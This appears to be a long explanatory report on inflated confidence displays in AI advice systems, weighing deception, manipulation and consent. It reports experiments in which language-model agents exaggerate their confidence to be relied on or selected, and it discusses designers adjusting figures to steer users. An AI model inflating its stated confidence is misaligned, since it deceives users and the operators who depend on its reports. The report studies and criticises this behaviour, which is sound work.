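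A user who knows how often the agent bluffs works out that "high" now means a 59.6% chance of success. This is just below the 60% she needs, so she does every task herself. She avoids the loss but can't recover the 12.5, because she can't tell from the reports which of the 77 tasks are hard.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that the bluffing eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation for a user who takes reports at face value, averaged over all 100 combinations, which include different shares of honest agents. Even for a user who knows the agent's reporting habits and how common honest agents are, 71% of that loss would remain. These figures use the model's measured behaviour only for the first round. For the second, the researchers assume that a strategic agent always reports "high", as the theory predicts.

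The harm shrinks as the share of capable agents rises. If all agents are strategic, a user who takes their reports at face value is better off with them only if more than 64% are capable. Even if all are capable, she loses 36% of the gains.

### When miscalibration is costly

A strategic agent in the Confidence Game risks only its future work. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) study a platform that also faces a penalty for miscalibration itself, such as damage to its reputation. The penalty is the average gap between the platform's forecasts and the true frequencies, multiplied by λ, the penalty per unit of error.

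In one example, a quarter of the products on sale are good. A buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 on a bad one, while the platform wants to sell as many as possible. If there is no penalty for miscalibration, the platform would give every product its most persuasive forecast, so buyers would ignore the forecasts and buy nothing. If the strength of the penalty, λ, is at least 2, the platform can describe half its products as "50% likely to be good" and buyers will believe it. Out of 100 products, it says this about all 25 good ones and 25 of the 75 bad ones. For smaller values of λ, buyers buy a product described this way only with probability λ/2, which is just low enough to stop the platform from describing more bad products the same way.

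As in the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't benefit buyers, because the 25 gains cancel the 25 losses. Here, a higher cost of miscalibration makes the platform more credible and more profitable without making its forecasts more useful to buyers.

Some real platforms are miscalibrated. Redfin, an American property website, defines a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 hot homes in the Chicago area in 2018 and found that only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. Overstating the chance of a sale could hurry buyers into making offers, but the gap could also come from an unintentional error in the algorithm.

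### Changing the incentives

Scoring each confidence report against the outcome can discourage exaggeration. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of six language-model agents. A coordinating program selected the two agents in each group that reported the highest confidence. When selection was the only reward, agents reported confidence 0.218 higher than under neutral instructions, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off for selection. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off.

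The Brier score did not stop the agents from exaggerating because it penalises small exaggerations only slightly. The expected penalty for exaggerating by d is proportional to d², while the benefit of being selected is fixed. If selection is worth 0.10 and the expected penalty is d², an agent 10 percentage points below the cut-off can cross it for an expected penalty of only 0.01.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also charged agents the value of being selected, and they checked outcomes at random, including those of agents that were not selected. With a tool that calculated the payoff of each possible report, two versions of this method reduced the share of agents crossing the cut-off to 2.1% and 0.8%, compared with 75.3% under the Brier score alone. The method suits an operator that controls the agents' rewards, but an ordinary user can't make a company give back what it earns from her reliance.

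Designers can also change the user's incentives. In *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI's displayed uncertainty is a strategic signal because people form habits of accepting or checking its answers in response to it over time. How the display affects those habits depends on the feedback and rewards that come with it. In a pilot with 180 participants, feedback on each answer and a scoring rule for users led people to check more often and roughly halved how often they accepted wrong advice unchecked. The AI's way of reporting uncertainty stayed fixed, so the pilot doesn't show how a self-interested AI would respond to more careful users.

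### The weather forecast precedent

The Weather Channel's forecasts may be a precedent for confidence figures that serve the forecaster's interests. Bickel and Kim found that when its same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain or snow, it rained or snowed only 5.5% of the time. The exaggeration mostly affected small chances like this one.

The Weather Channel had a commercial reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. According to a passage quoted on Econlib, an economics website, viewers blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. In the passage, the channel's Dr. Rose says that without any bias towards rain "we'd probably be in trouble".

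Bickel and Kim, who had consulted Rose about the channel's methods, suggested a technical cause. The channel's forecasters edited a description such as "partly cloudy", and a program then adjusted the percentages to fit. The program seemed to treat all chances below 30% as nearly equivalent. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix an error that protects it from complaints.

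The exaggeration affected some viewers more than others. Someone who hates getting wet loses little by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. But a builder who stopped work whenever the forecast reached 20% would have stopped unnecessarily on about 94 of every 100 days with a 20% forecast, because those days stayed dry.

### Telling helpful inflation from self-serving inflation

A calibration test can't show whose interests a display serves. A display that inflates confidence to help users fails the test by design, while the platform in Guo and Shmaya's example passes but gives buyers no benefit. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that a forecaster can also pass with vague forecasts, such as the same average figure every day.

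Miscalibration by a designer with other interests can help or harm the user, depending on how much is allowed. Feng and Tang construct an example in which a self-interested designer may miscalibrate up to a fixed limit and the user treats the displayed figures as accurate. With perfect calibration, the user's average payoff is 0 and the designer's is 0.75. If the designer may have an ECE of up to 0.05, both do better, with payoffs of about 2.2 and 2.25. At that limit, the designer benefits from no longer hiding an outcome that is sure to happen among less certain ones, so the user sometimes sees a truthful 100% and can act on it. However, the user does worse than with perfect calibration if the limit is 0.025, and suffers unlimited losses if it is above 0.05.

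An outsider would learn more by randomly assigning users to the honest or the adjusted display and comparing their final decisions. Greater reliance on the AI would not show whose interests the adjustment serves, because a designer working for the user and one paid a fee for each use both want it. The most revealing cases are those where users are usually right and the AI is often wrong. In those cases, the designer working for the user would leave the displayed confidence alone or lower it, while the one paid for each use has a reason to raise it.

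An outsider with access to the system could also vary the payment. Arghal and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both compared a model's confidence under neutral instructions with its confidence when reliance or selection earned a payment. If the displayed confidence rises with the payment while the task and the user stay the same, the user's needs can't explain the increase. The outsider would also have to check the answers users rejected, because a system could otherwise hide its weak answers by discouraging people from using them.

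These methods work only where the interests of the user and the designer differ. In the painting task, the AI was far more accurate than its users, so a designer working for the users and one with other interests would both have inflated the displayed confidence. Their choices might differ only later, once users had learned to give the advice its proper weight and the designer working for them would remove the inflation.

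## Ways to improve reliance without changing the figure

It can be hard to tell whether a designer has inflated the displayed confidence to help users or to serve the designer's own interests. If an honest display could bring the same gains, there would be little reason to accept that risk. A designer can keep the figure honest and still choose when to show advice, help users judge their own answers, or add a recommendation.

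### A personalised adviser

A selective adviser asks for the user's answer first and shows the AI's answer only if doing so is likely to improve her decision. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed one that uses a model of how likely each user is to accept advice that contradicts her, given her own confidence and the AI's. To build the model, the designer must record the user's answers, her confidence and the advice she accepted during a trial period on cases where mistakes do no harm.

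The adviser compares her expected loss with and without advice. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a mistake costs 1. The AI disagrees with the user and is right with probability q, she would accept its answer with probability a, and reconsidering takes time worth k. Her expected loss is q without advice and a(1−q) + (1−a)q + k with it. Advice therefore helps only if

$$a(2q-1) > k.$$

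If a is 50% and k is 0.1, advice that is 80% likely to be right passes this test (0.30), but advice that is 55% likely to be right fails it (0.05). If the user accepts only 10% of contradictory advice, even the 80% advice fails (0.06), because she would probably spend the time and keep her answer.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated experts and based the experts' responses to advice on findings by Wang and colleagues. In one heart-disease setting, the expert was right 83% of the time and an ordinary AI model was right 78% of the time. Showing that model's advice on every case made the expert's decisions worse, even when reconsidering carried no penalty. The selective adviser improved the decisions in some conditions and avoided the losses caused by the ordinary model in the others.

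The confidence it displayed could still mislead. Each piece of advice comes from an if-then rule, and the displayed confidence is how often that rule was right in the past cases it covered. In another simulation, advice that contradicted the expert had an average confidence of 87% but was right only 35% of the time. The ordinary model had the same problem. Because the expert was usually right, a large share of an adviser's mistakes occurred when it contradicted her. A display calibrated for the user's own confidence, like the binning method described earlier, could correct this.

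The advice was still worth giving, because a missed case of heart disease counted three times as much as a false alarm. The expert missed 70% fewer cases, although she made 18% more mistakes overall. An honest display could have shown the lower figure with an explanation of why the advice was worth following anyway.

The method also favours persuasive advice. When the simulated expert was overconfident, the method learned to give advice with higher confidence, which the expert was more likely to accept. The designer is therefore still choosing figures partly for their effect on the user, even if each one accurately records a rule's past performance.

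### Selective advice with real users

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had already tested a simpler version on 1,096 crowd workers. Each participant forecast how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of their pretrial release. After each forecast, a program determined whether to show an algorithm's risk estimate. The researchers had trained the program on 6,250 earlier forecasts by other people, so it needed no history of the individual user.

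| When the estimate appeared | Score | Average movement towards the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 32% |
| At random | 0.755 | 77% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 81% |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 79% |

The score is 1 minus the squared error of the final forecast, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Well-timed advice therefore closed about a third of the gap between constant advice and the algorithm. A second score, based on the absolute error, rose more, from 0.578 to 0.622, but it rewards extreme forecasts. If the real risk is 30%, a forecast of 0% scores 0.70 on average and an accurate forecast scores 0.58.

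People followed the estimate much more closely when they saw it less often. This also held within the random group, where those who received less advice responded to it more strongly. Showing advice selectively can therefore increase reliance, as inflating the figure does, without displaying a false one. But showing advice less often didn't improve decisions by itself, since people who received it at random scored lower than those who always received it. With well-timed advice, people wrongly rated fewer defendants who kept the terms as high-risk (23%, against 38% with constant advice), but they missed more of those who broke them (51% against 42%).

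Noti and Chen kept the risk algorithm separate from the program that decided when to give advice, partly so that training would make the risk estimates accurate rather than bias them to influence users.

People respond differently to selective advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions. For about half of them, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two. Self-rated experts accepted that advice 53% of the time if they had experienced the selective AI and 38% of the time if they had always received advice. The other participants accepted it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

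The researchers told the first group that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, but they withheld the advice at random. The result is therefore about how people react to an adviser described as selective, not the value of good timing. The comparison may also make selective advice look better than it is. On two decisions, the AI that always gave advice told people to choose a different option even if theirs was equally good, which may have put off the more confident participants.

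Withholding wrong advice can also have side effects. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute breathing problems, each of whom could have any combination of three conditions. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions where the system would withhold its prediction:

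| | Accuracy | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed needed treatment as often as when they saw those predictions. Some may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The problem was much smaller among clinicians who had used AI in their practice, but they also differed from the others in age and training. A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold.

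Selective advice still steers users by controlling what they see, but unlike inflated confidence, it doesn't depend on their misunderstanding the figure. A designer can explain the rule and let users request the withheld estimate, whereas people who learned that an AI exaggerated its confidence relied on it too little. Even an explained rule can still change decisions in unintended ways, as the clinicians' results show.

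### Practice with feedback

A designer can also help users judge their own answers. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of doing this with 241 people who predicted incomes from personal profiles without an AI. One group had to consider why each answer might be wrong, another bet on their answers, and a third practised on 20 profiles with feedback beforehand. All three groups became more accurate than a control group, but betting did not significantly improve calibration. Considering why an answer might be wrong did, but people found it more demanding.

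The feedback showed the right answer after each prediction and labelled the person's confidence as matched, too high or too low. These labels apply calibration to a single answer, as the logic-puzzle study did. At the end of practice, a chart compared confidence with accuracy over the whole session, which is a sounder way to judge calibration.

In a further experiment, 117 people made 20 predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed calibrated confidence. Those who had practised with feedback were better calibrated and more accurate, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever was more confident. Underreliance fell, but overreliance did not change significantly.

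Much of this gain may have come from learning the task. The control group had no comparable practice, while the group that practised was already right 78% of the time before seeing the advice and did not improve significantly after seeing it. The measure of underreliance also includes every wrong final answer given after correct advice, so it falls when people's initial answers are better. On cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

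Even so, practice has an advantage over inflating the displayed confidence because it gives people true information about themselves and can leave them better at the task without the AI. Practice also makes inflation less useful, since people who see outcomes can learn to discount an exaggerated display.

The feedback has to include real outcomes. Participants in Noti and Chen's experiment saw only the algorithm's estimates, and their own forecasts moved closer to those estimates without becoming much more accurate. The algorithm never forecast zero risk, and participants who always saw its estimate almost stopped doing so. People without advice forecast zero risk 10.5% of the time, and these forecasts were more accurate than their forecasts in general.

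### Self-confidence shaping

Takayanagi and colleagues propose moving a user's confidence to the level that would make her rely on the AI appropriately, even if that level doesn't match her accuracy. In their share-price experiment, simple models used details about the person and the text to predict whether the person's confidence would be above or below the median, and they were right about 67% of the time.

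The researchers wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each company summary, all with the same facts, to see what might change people's confidence in their own judgement. People were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than the neutral one. A system could therefore make the text more emotive to encourage a user to trust her own judgement, and more neutral to encourage her to consider the AI's.

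The researchers report a potential improvement in team performance of nearly 50%, but this figure compares how often people accepted advice at different levels of confidence:

| AI's advice | Accepted by confident users | Accepted by unsure users |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| Wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

The increase from 27.9% to 41.2% is about 48% in relative terms. It isn't a measured gain in accuracy, and nobody tested whether rewording the text would produce it. People who felt unsure may also have differed in other ways from those who felt confident.

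A system could choose the better direction each time only if it knew whether the advice was right, and in that case it could just correct the advice. If it instead made every confident user unsure, and users then behaved as the table suggests, they would accept right advice 13 points more often and wrong advice 22 points more often. Accuracy would improve only if the AI were right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

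This method steers people at least as much as an inflated figure does. It changes the material they use to form their own view, and a positive summary might make a price rise seem more likely. Users can check a percentage against outcomes, but they have no similar way to detect a deliberate change of tone. Ma and colleagues present their approach as preserving users' autonomy, a claim that is easier to defend when people see their actual record.

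### An honest figure with a recommendation

A display could show the honest estimate beside an explicit recommendation, such as "80% confident: accept" or "60% confident: check". In the earlier example of 100 pieces of advice, if the wary user followed recommendations to accept at 80% and 95%, her accuracy would rise from 71% to 77%, the same gain as from inflating the displayed confidence.

Leaving the figure unchanged also protects users who receive a wrong recommendation, such as the earlier user who was 90% sure of the opposite answer and was misled by an inflated 94%.

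*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommended answers moved people from a cautious decision threshold to a more permissive one, while their overall performance stayed the same. Expertise did not prevent the shift. The experiment tested recommended answers, so advice to accept or check an answer might work differently.

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment, the two-level message helped specialists, but it replaced the exact score. If a display shows both, users may keep reacting to the score as they did before.

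### How the options compare

| Method | Measured gain | What the designer must know about the user | What the user doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated confidence | 5.2 points of accuracy in the British experiment | How people typically respond to advice | The honest estimate |
| Well-timed advice | Score of 0.781, against 0.770 with constant advice | Her own forecast for each case | The AI's estimate in 63% of cases |
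| Withholding wrong predictions | 55% accuracy on the affected decisions, against 50% | Nothing | The withheld predictions |
| Personalised adviser | Simulations only | Her answers, confidence and past responses to advice | Withheld advice, and why the system chose the advice it shows |
| Practice with feedback | Higher accuracy before and after advice | Her practice answers and confidence | Nothing |
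| Self-confidence shaping | No test of final decisions | Her likely confidence | The purpose of the wording |
| Honest figure with a recommendation | Not measured in these experiments | Roughly how accurate she is alone | Nothing, if the display explains its rule |

None of these studies compared its method with an adjusted confidence display, so the gains in the table can't be used to rank the methods. The inflated display was also tested under unusually favourable conditions, because the AI was much more accurate than its users. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to the different methods, using the same task and the same AI. It should also include the simplest honest alternative, stating the AI's accuracy correctly, which the 2022 experiments did not do for the art task.

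## Honesty, manipulation and consent

Even if inflated confidence improved decisions more than any honest alternative, a designer would still have to justify showing people a figure that the system doesn't support. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead the user, and wrote that their aim was only to show why designers should take human behaviour into account.

### Deception and the translation reply

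If a system displays 94% confidence when its actual estimate is 80%, about 20 in 100 such answers will be wrong, rather than the 6 implied by the display. The displayed figure therefore misstates the system's reliability, even when the answer beside it is right.

The designer is usually responsible for that statement. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) that honesty applies only to systems that people can sensibly trust as they trust a person, not to those they merely rely on, like an alarm clock. An image classifier is closer to the alarm clock, but the people who chose its confidence transformation can be honest or dishonest with its users.

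Definitions differ on whether a well-meant false figure is a lie. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement chosen for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. This covers a company that inflates confidence to earn fees but not a designer who does so to help users. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, count as a lie any assertion the speaker doesn't believe, but consider it unethical only if it breaks a trust the speaker invited. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening.

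Inflating the displayed confidence gives an accurate belief only to users who misread the figure in the way the designer expects. If a user reads 94% as 80%, showing her 94% when the honest estimate is 80% leaves her with the right belief, while showing her 80% would mislead her. A defender of inflation can argue that her belief matters more than the figure. The table shows what three kinds of user would believe when the honest estimate is 80%. The last row uses the formula that Li and Steyvers fitted to their average participant before any learning.

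| User | Belief when shown 80% | Error | Belief when shown 94% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the figure as half its log-odds | 67% | 13 points | 80% | None |
| Takes the figure at face value | 80% | None | 94% | 14 points |
| Average participant in the moving-dots experiment | 83% | 3 points | 92% | 12 points |

If the first two kinds of user were equally common, the average error would be about 7 points with either display. Inflating the displayed figure would only move the error from people who misread it to people who read it correctly.

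The reply also fails for a user who understands what 80% confidence means but gives it too little weight, because inflating the number then improves her decision only by giving her a false belief about the AI. That belief could affect whether she asks for a second opinion, pays for the system or uses it for another task.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues give an example of a false figure that offsets a predictable error. Moritz, Bella and Kin often go climbing together, and Bella is always 15 minutes late. Moritz wants to meet at 16.30, so he says 16.15. Kin knows about the trick and understands that Moritz means 16.30, but Bella doesn't know about it. They conclude that the same sentence is honest towards Kin and dishonest towards Bella. The researchers judge an act's honesty by whether it gives the other person good reason, in light of all the facts, to trust the speaker to cooperate.

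Secretly inflating an AI system's displayed confidence treats its users like Bella. It also affects people who don't have the bias. A punctual friend who didn't know about the trick would arrive at 16.15 and wait 15 minutes.

Dishonesty isn't always wrong. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues accept that someone may lie to a murderer to save a life. But a designer who misleads users needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the dishonesty, and helping them date a few more paintings correctly is a weak reason.

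A true statement can also be dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues retell a story in which pursuers ask Saint Athanasius where Athanasius is, and he truthfully answers, "Not far away". A two-level message such as "above 50%" could mislead in the same way if a designer chose it to make a score of 55% seem much higher. The message is easier to defend if users know an exact score exists and can ask to see it.

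### Figures passed to other people

The translation reply also assumes that the figure reaches only the person it was designed for. A doctor may tell a patient that the AI was 94% sure, or write this in the patient's notes. The patient may not share the doctor's bias, and a program that uses the notes will treat 94% as the AI's actual estimate. If a hospital requires a second opinion whenever the AI's confidence is below 90%, a case with an actual estimate of 80% that was displayed as 94% would skip that check.

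Combining inflated figures makes the problem worse. Suppose two independent systems each give an 80% chance to the same one of two equally likely diagnoses. Adding their log-odds gives 94%, or about one error in 17 cases. If the notes instead list each system's figure as 94%, the same calculation gives 99.6%, or about one error in 257.

A designer could store the honest estimate and show the inflated one only on screen. Anyone who opened the record would then see the difference, so the inflation would probably not stay secret for long.

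People also need different amounts of certainty. In another example from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Norma has read a weather report and believes that it won't rain. She can reasonably plan her own day on that belief. But if Bob asks her about the weather before a hike that would be dangerous in rain, she shouldn't simply tell him it will stay dry, because he would want to know that she could be wrong. An inflated display hides this kind of doubt. A user who should act only when the chance of success is above 90% would act on a displayed 94%, even though the real chance is 80%.

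### Manipulation and the announcement test

Some critics would object to inflating an AI's displayed confidence even if doing so left every user with a more accurate belief. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, and rules out persuasion techniques that exploit biases. An inflated figure gives the user no new evidence. It offsets one error with another and leaves her as poor at weighing advice as before. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) points out that an AI with a model of a person's mind can use it to manipulate her as well as to collaborate with her.

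Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the adjusted figure as a *nudge*, a change in presentation that steers people without removing any of their options. They argue that people have poor intuition for probability, so a user may not fully understand what 70% means. Every display influences decisions to some extent, whether it uses a percentage or a phrase and whether the advice appears before or after the user answers. It therefore seems reasonable for designers to choose the display that leads to the best decisions.

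This is a good argument for changing the format of a display, but not its content. "Right in 8 out of 10 such cases" may be easier to absorb than "80%", and both are true statements of the same fact, whereas displaying 94% would change the claim.

A useful test is whether the display would still work if the designer told users how it worked. A larger typeface would pass, and so would a multicalibrated figure. Users who knew that the figure already included their own confidence might use it better, because they would be less likely to count that confidence twice. Telling users that "very likely" means an estimate of about 80% would make the phrase clearer.

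Secretly inflating the confidence an AI displays does badly on this test. Users who know the formula can undo the inflation, and people who learn that an AI is overconfident may overcorrect, as participants did in the 2024 experiment with city photographs.

A chatbot that inflates its displayed confidence also has to handle follow-up questions. *Truthful AI* proposes asking a truthful system whether something it said earlier was misleading. If a user asks the chatbot whether its 94% answers are right 94% of the time, it must either reveal the inflation or make another false statement.

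Inflating the displayed confidence could pass the announcement test if people kept misreading percentages even after someone explained the error, as they keep seeing an optical illusion. Users who knew the formula would then still make better decisions with the adjusted figure. An experimenter could check this by explaining the formula to only one of two groups, but nobody appears to have done so with a display designed to help.

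### Deceptive signals on self-driving cars

*Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025) gives some idea of how people react to a warning about well-meant deception. It reports an experiment on external human-machine interfaces, which are displays on the outside of self-driving cars that show other road users what the car is about to do.

Liu and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is going straight while a human driver wants to turn left across its path. The car plans to go first but signals that it will yield, so the driver expects it to slow down. If she still decides to let it pass, she brakes harder to stay behind it, which leaves a larger gap between the two vehicles. The researchers fitted a game-theory model to 484 real crossings at an intersection in Shanghai and estimated that such deception could have improved safety in 40 of them, including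 some in which the car planned to let the driver go first.

They then tested 24 licensed drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver met a car without signals, a car whose signals were always true, and a car whose signals followed the model and could be false. The researchers had warned half of the drivers that the signals might be false. These are the drivers' average ratings of their trust in the signals, on a scale from 0 to 10:

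| | Signals always true | Signals could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers not warned | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| Drivers warned | 5.17 | 4.58 |

The warning lowered trust by more than 3 points even when every signal was true. Whether the signals could actually be false made much less difference, and the researchers concluded that people are unlikely to detect the deception. When the driver had received the warning, the vehicles also took longer to pass each other than they did without the warning, and longer than they did with no signals at all.

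The deception itself improved safety only slightly. Among drivers who had not been warned, the average time between the two vehicles passing the same point was 2.80 seconds without signals, 3.27 seconds with true signals and 3.40 seconds with signals that could be false. With only 12 drivers, the 0.13-second difference between true and possibly false signals is weak evidence. True signals led to longer gaps among warned drivers than among unwarned ones, so the warning may also have made drivers more careful.

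The signals concerned a car's intentions, so the result may not apply to confidence figures. The warning was also vague, whereas a published formula would let users work out the honest estimate. Still, the experiment suggests that well-meant deception can harm honest designers too, because people who learn that some displays mislead them for their own good may also trust accurate displays less. Liu and colleagues do not advocate the deception they studied, and they recommend avoiding controversial strategies while public acceptance of self-driving cars is at an early stage.

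### Paternalism and benefits to other people

Misleading people for their own good is paternalistic, because someone else decides what is good for them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compared white lies by AI systems with those of doctors who hide bad news to avoid demoralising a patient. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), they call their own position on such lies "patronizing" and say that this position depends on how competent the AI is and how sure it can be of the consequences.

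The designers of the inflated display could not be very sure of its effects. Their model of the user estimated the size of those effects poorly, even on the tasks they had fitted it to. Predicting the consequences for doctors or judges, whose behaviour the model didn't cover, would be even harder.

When someone is answering quiz questions for a bonus, a designer can reasonably argue that changing the displayed confidence helps her get the right answers, which is what she wants. But a user may also want to learn the task, understand the evidence or make up her own mind, and a formula fitted only to final answers doesn't account for these aims.

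The objection from paternalism doesn't apply in the same way when the user's mistakes harm someone else. In *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, Swaminathan and Danks (2024) imagine a doctor who enjoys performing unusual surgery and therefore tends to overestimate how sick patients are. If the doctor adds 10 points to every severity score, an AI rewarded for accurate final diagnoses would learn to show 60 for a patient whose real score is 70, a deception that benefits the patient. In *When Can My AI Lie?* (2023), they discuss an AI that exaggerates or understates some patients' symptoms to correct for a clinician's racial bias, which keeps those patients from getting the care they need.

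Swaminathan and Danks argue in the later paper that a designer may build in such compensation under five conditions:

1. Good evidence shows that the user's values harm someone.
2. The designer has good reason to think that a reasonable person in that position would agree to the compensation if told in advance.
3. The goal matters much more, morally, than what the user wants, and is realistic.
4. The system compensates no more than it needs to.
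5. The system actively limits the harmful side effects.

They present these conditions as sufficient, so compensation might be acceptable in other cases too. They also say a designer shouldn't deceive users if there is another way to reach the goal.

The inflated display from 2022 doesn't fit these conditions well. The participants wanted accurate answers, so there was no need to override their goal for a more important one. The formula also changed the figures for everyone, including people who needed no correction, so it compensated more than it had to. Honest methods were also available, such as stating the AI's accuracy correctly or timing the advice as Noti and Chen did.

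The conditions are also hard to check in the cases that fit them better. A designer might mistake a doctor's knowledge for bias and hide accurate information from her. Swaminathan and Danks warn that a user who keeps missing her own goals may push harder for them, which leads the AI to compensate more. If she discovers that the AI has been compensating, she may see it as a betrayal and stop using the system.

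### Consent

Users could agree in advance to a display that sometimes misleads them, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. A notice might explain that the system adjusts the confidence it displays to improve decisions and doesn't show the size of each adjustment. But such a notice is close to the vague warning that lowered drivers' trust in true signals. Swaminathan and Danks also note that asking for consent could undo the benefit of the compensation.

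Consent can also come from a shared convention. Kim and colleagues describe a car dealer who falsely says nobody in the area can buy a certain car for less than $25,000, and a buyer who falsely says her budget is $20,000. Neither has behaved unethically, because both expect bluffing about price. But if the dealer lies about the airbags, he betrays a trust he invited, because buyers expect the truth about safety.

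A confidence figure is currently more like the statement about airbags, because people have no general reason to expect exaggeration. Participants in the 2022 experiments had been told that the advice was right about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that expectations differ between cultures and that people may trust a chatbot on subjects where they would doubt a human negotiator. A designer would therefore have to find out what users of a particular system expect.

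If exaggeration became a convention, it would deceive fewer people but also help fewer of them, because users would learn to discount the confidence figures. Users would also misjudge honest systems. Kim and colleagues describe a dealer whose lowest price really is $32,000. The buyer assumes he is bluffing, offers $26,000 and leaves disappointed. Someone used to inflated confidence might likewise read an honest 80% as 60%.

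A designer who can't ask users in advance could explain the display to other people like them, or to the users themselves after a trial, and ask whether they would have agreed to it. If most object, the designer can hardly claim that users would consent if they understood. But people sometimes choose to see less than the exact figure, as most of the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did.

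An employer can't consent to inflated confidence figures on behalf of the staff who believe them. When a hospital buys a system that shows such figures to its doctors, the patients also have an interest, since they bear the consequences of a mistake.

### Responsibility for mistakes

Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of one diagnosis and the AI's honest estimate for the only alternative is 80%. As in the earlier example, she would have kept her own diagnosis if the display had shown 80%, but it shows 94%, so she switches. The AI is wrong, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. The designer can say that switching was the better choice on the evidence and that the display reduces mistakes on average, but the doctor can object that she would have kept her diagnosis if she had known the real figure.

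Both statements may be true, but the designer should take much of the responsibility. Nobody can fairly blame the doctor for misjudging a risk that the display showed as 6% instead of 20%. With an honest display, the same mistake would have been among the errors everyone had reason to expect, and she would have accepted that risk knowingly.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe lay people as open to an AI telling lies when those lies help the whole team. But they note that a lie that goes wrong is judged more harshly than an honest mistake.

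Designers are still responsible for the results if they leave the confidence figure alone. If the gain of 5.2 percentage points in Britain carried over to a hospital, an honest display that people underused would lead to about five more mistakes in every 100 cases than an adjusted one. A designer who knew this would have a duty to act, but could do so by training the doctors or adding a recommendation to the honest figure.

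When a system learns to compensate by itself, as in the surgery example, the designer may not know that it is misleading anyone. The designer could find out by comparing the displayed confidence with the outcomes. Swaminathan and Danks suggested in their earlier paper that a compensating system should check whether its output could be defended before a professional association or a court. A designer could defend an honest 80% by pointing to past cases in which such answers were right 80% of the time, but could defend 94% only by arguing that the doctor couldn't be trusted with the real number.

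### Developers' honesty standards

Some developers have published rules that apply to displayed confidence. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also rules out white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike. Anthropic doesn't make honesty an absolute rule but wants it to work almost like one, partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

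The word "conveying" gives the translation reply some support, because the confidence a statement conveys depends on how the reader interprets it. Under this rule, Claude should arguably match its wording to its readers. But Anthropic also wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. If Claude's estimate is 80%, saying "I am 94% sure" breaks this second rule, even if the reader ends up believing 80%.

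Under Claude's honesty rules, a statement isn't dishonest if both sides know that it isn't a direct expression of Claude's views, and a user may even ask Claude to lie to her. A user who knowingly asked for exaggerated confidence would therefore not be deceived. A company that builds a product on Claude may not instruct it to give users false information that could deceive them. But the rules concern Claude's own assertions, so they don't directly cover separate software that changes a figure after Claude has produced it.

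A published standard doesn't show how a model behaves. Anthropic says on the web page for its constitution that Claude may not always live up to the document, and that the company will be open about this, for example in the reports it publishes with its models. Calibration results would fit naturally in such reports, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Ranking the designs

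The objections apply to some designs much more than to others. The table lists four designs from the easiest to defend to the hardest.

| Design | Is the displayed statement true? | Effect of explaining it to users | Who may still be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibrated figure | Yes | May help them use it | People who don't know that it includes the user's own confidence |
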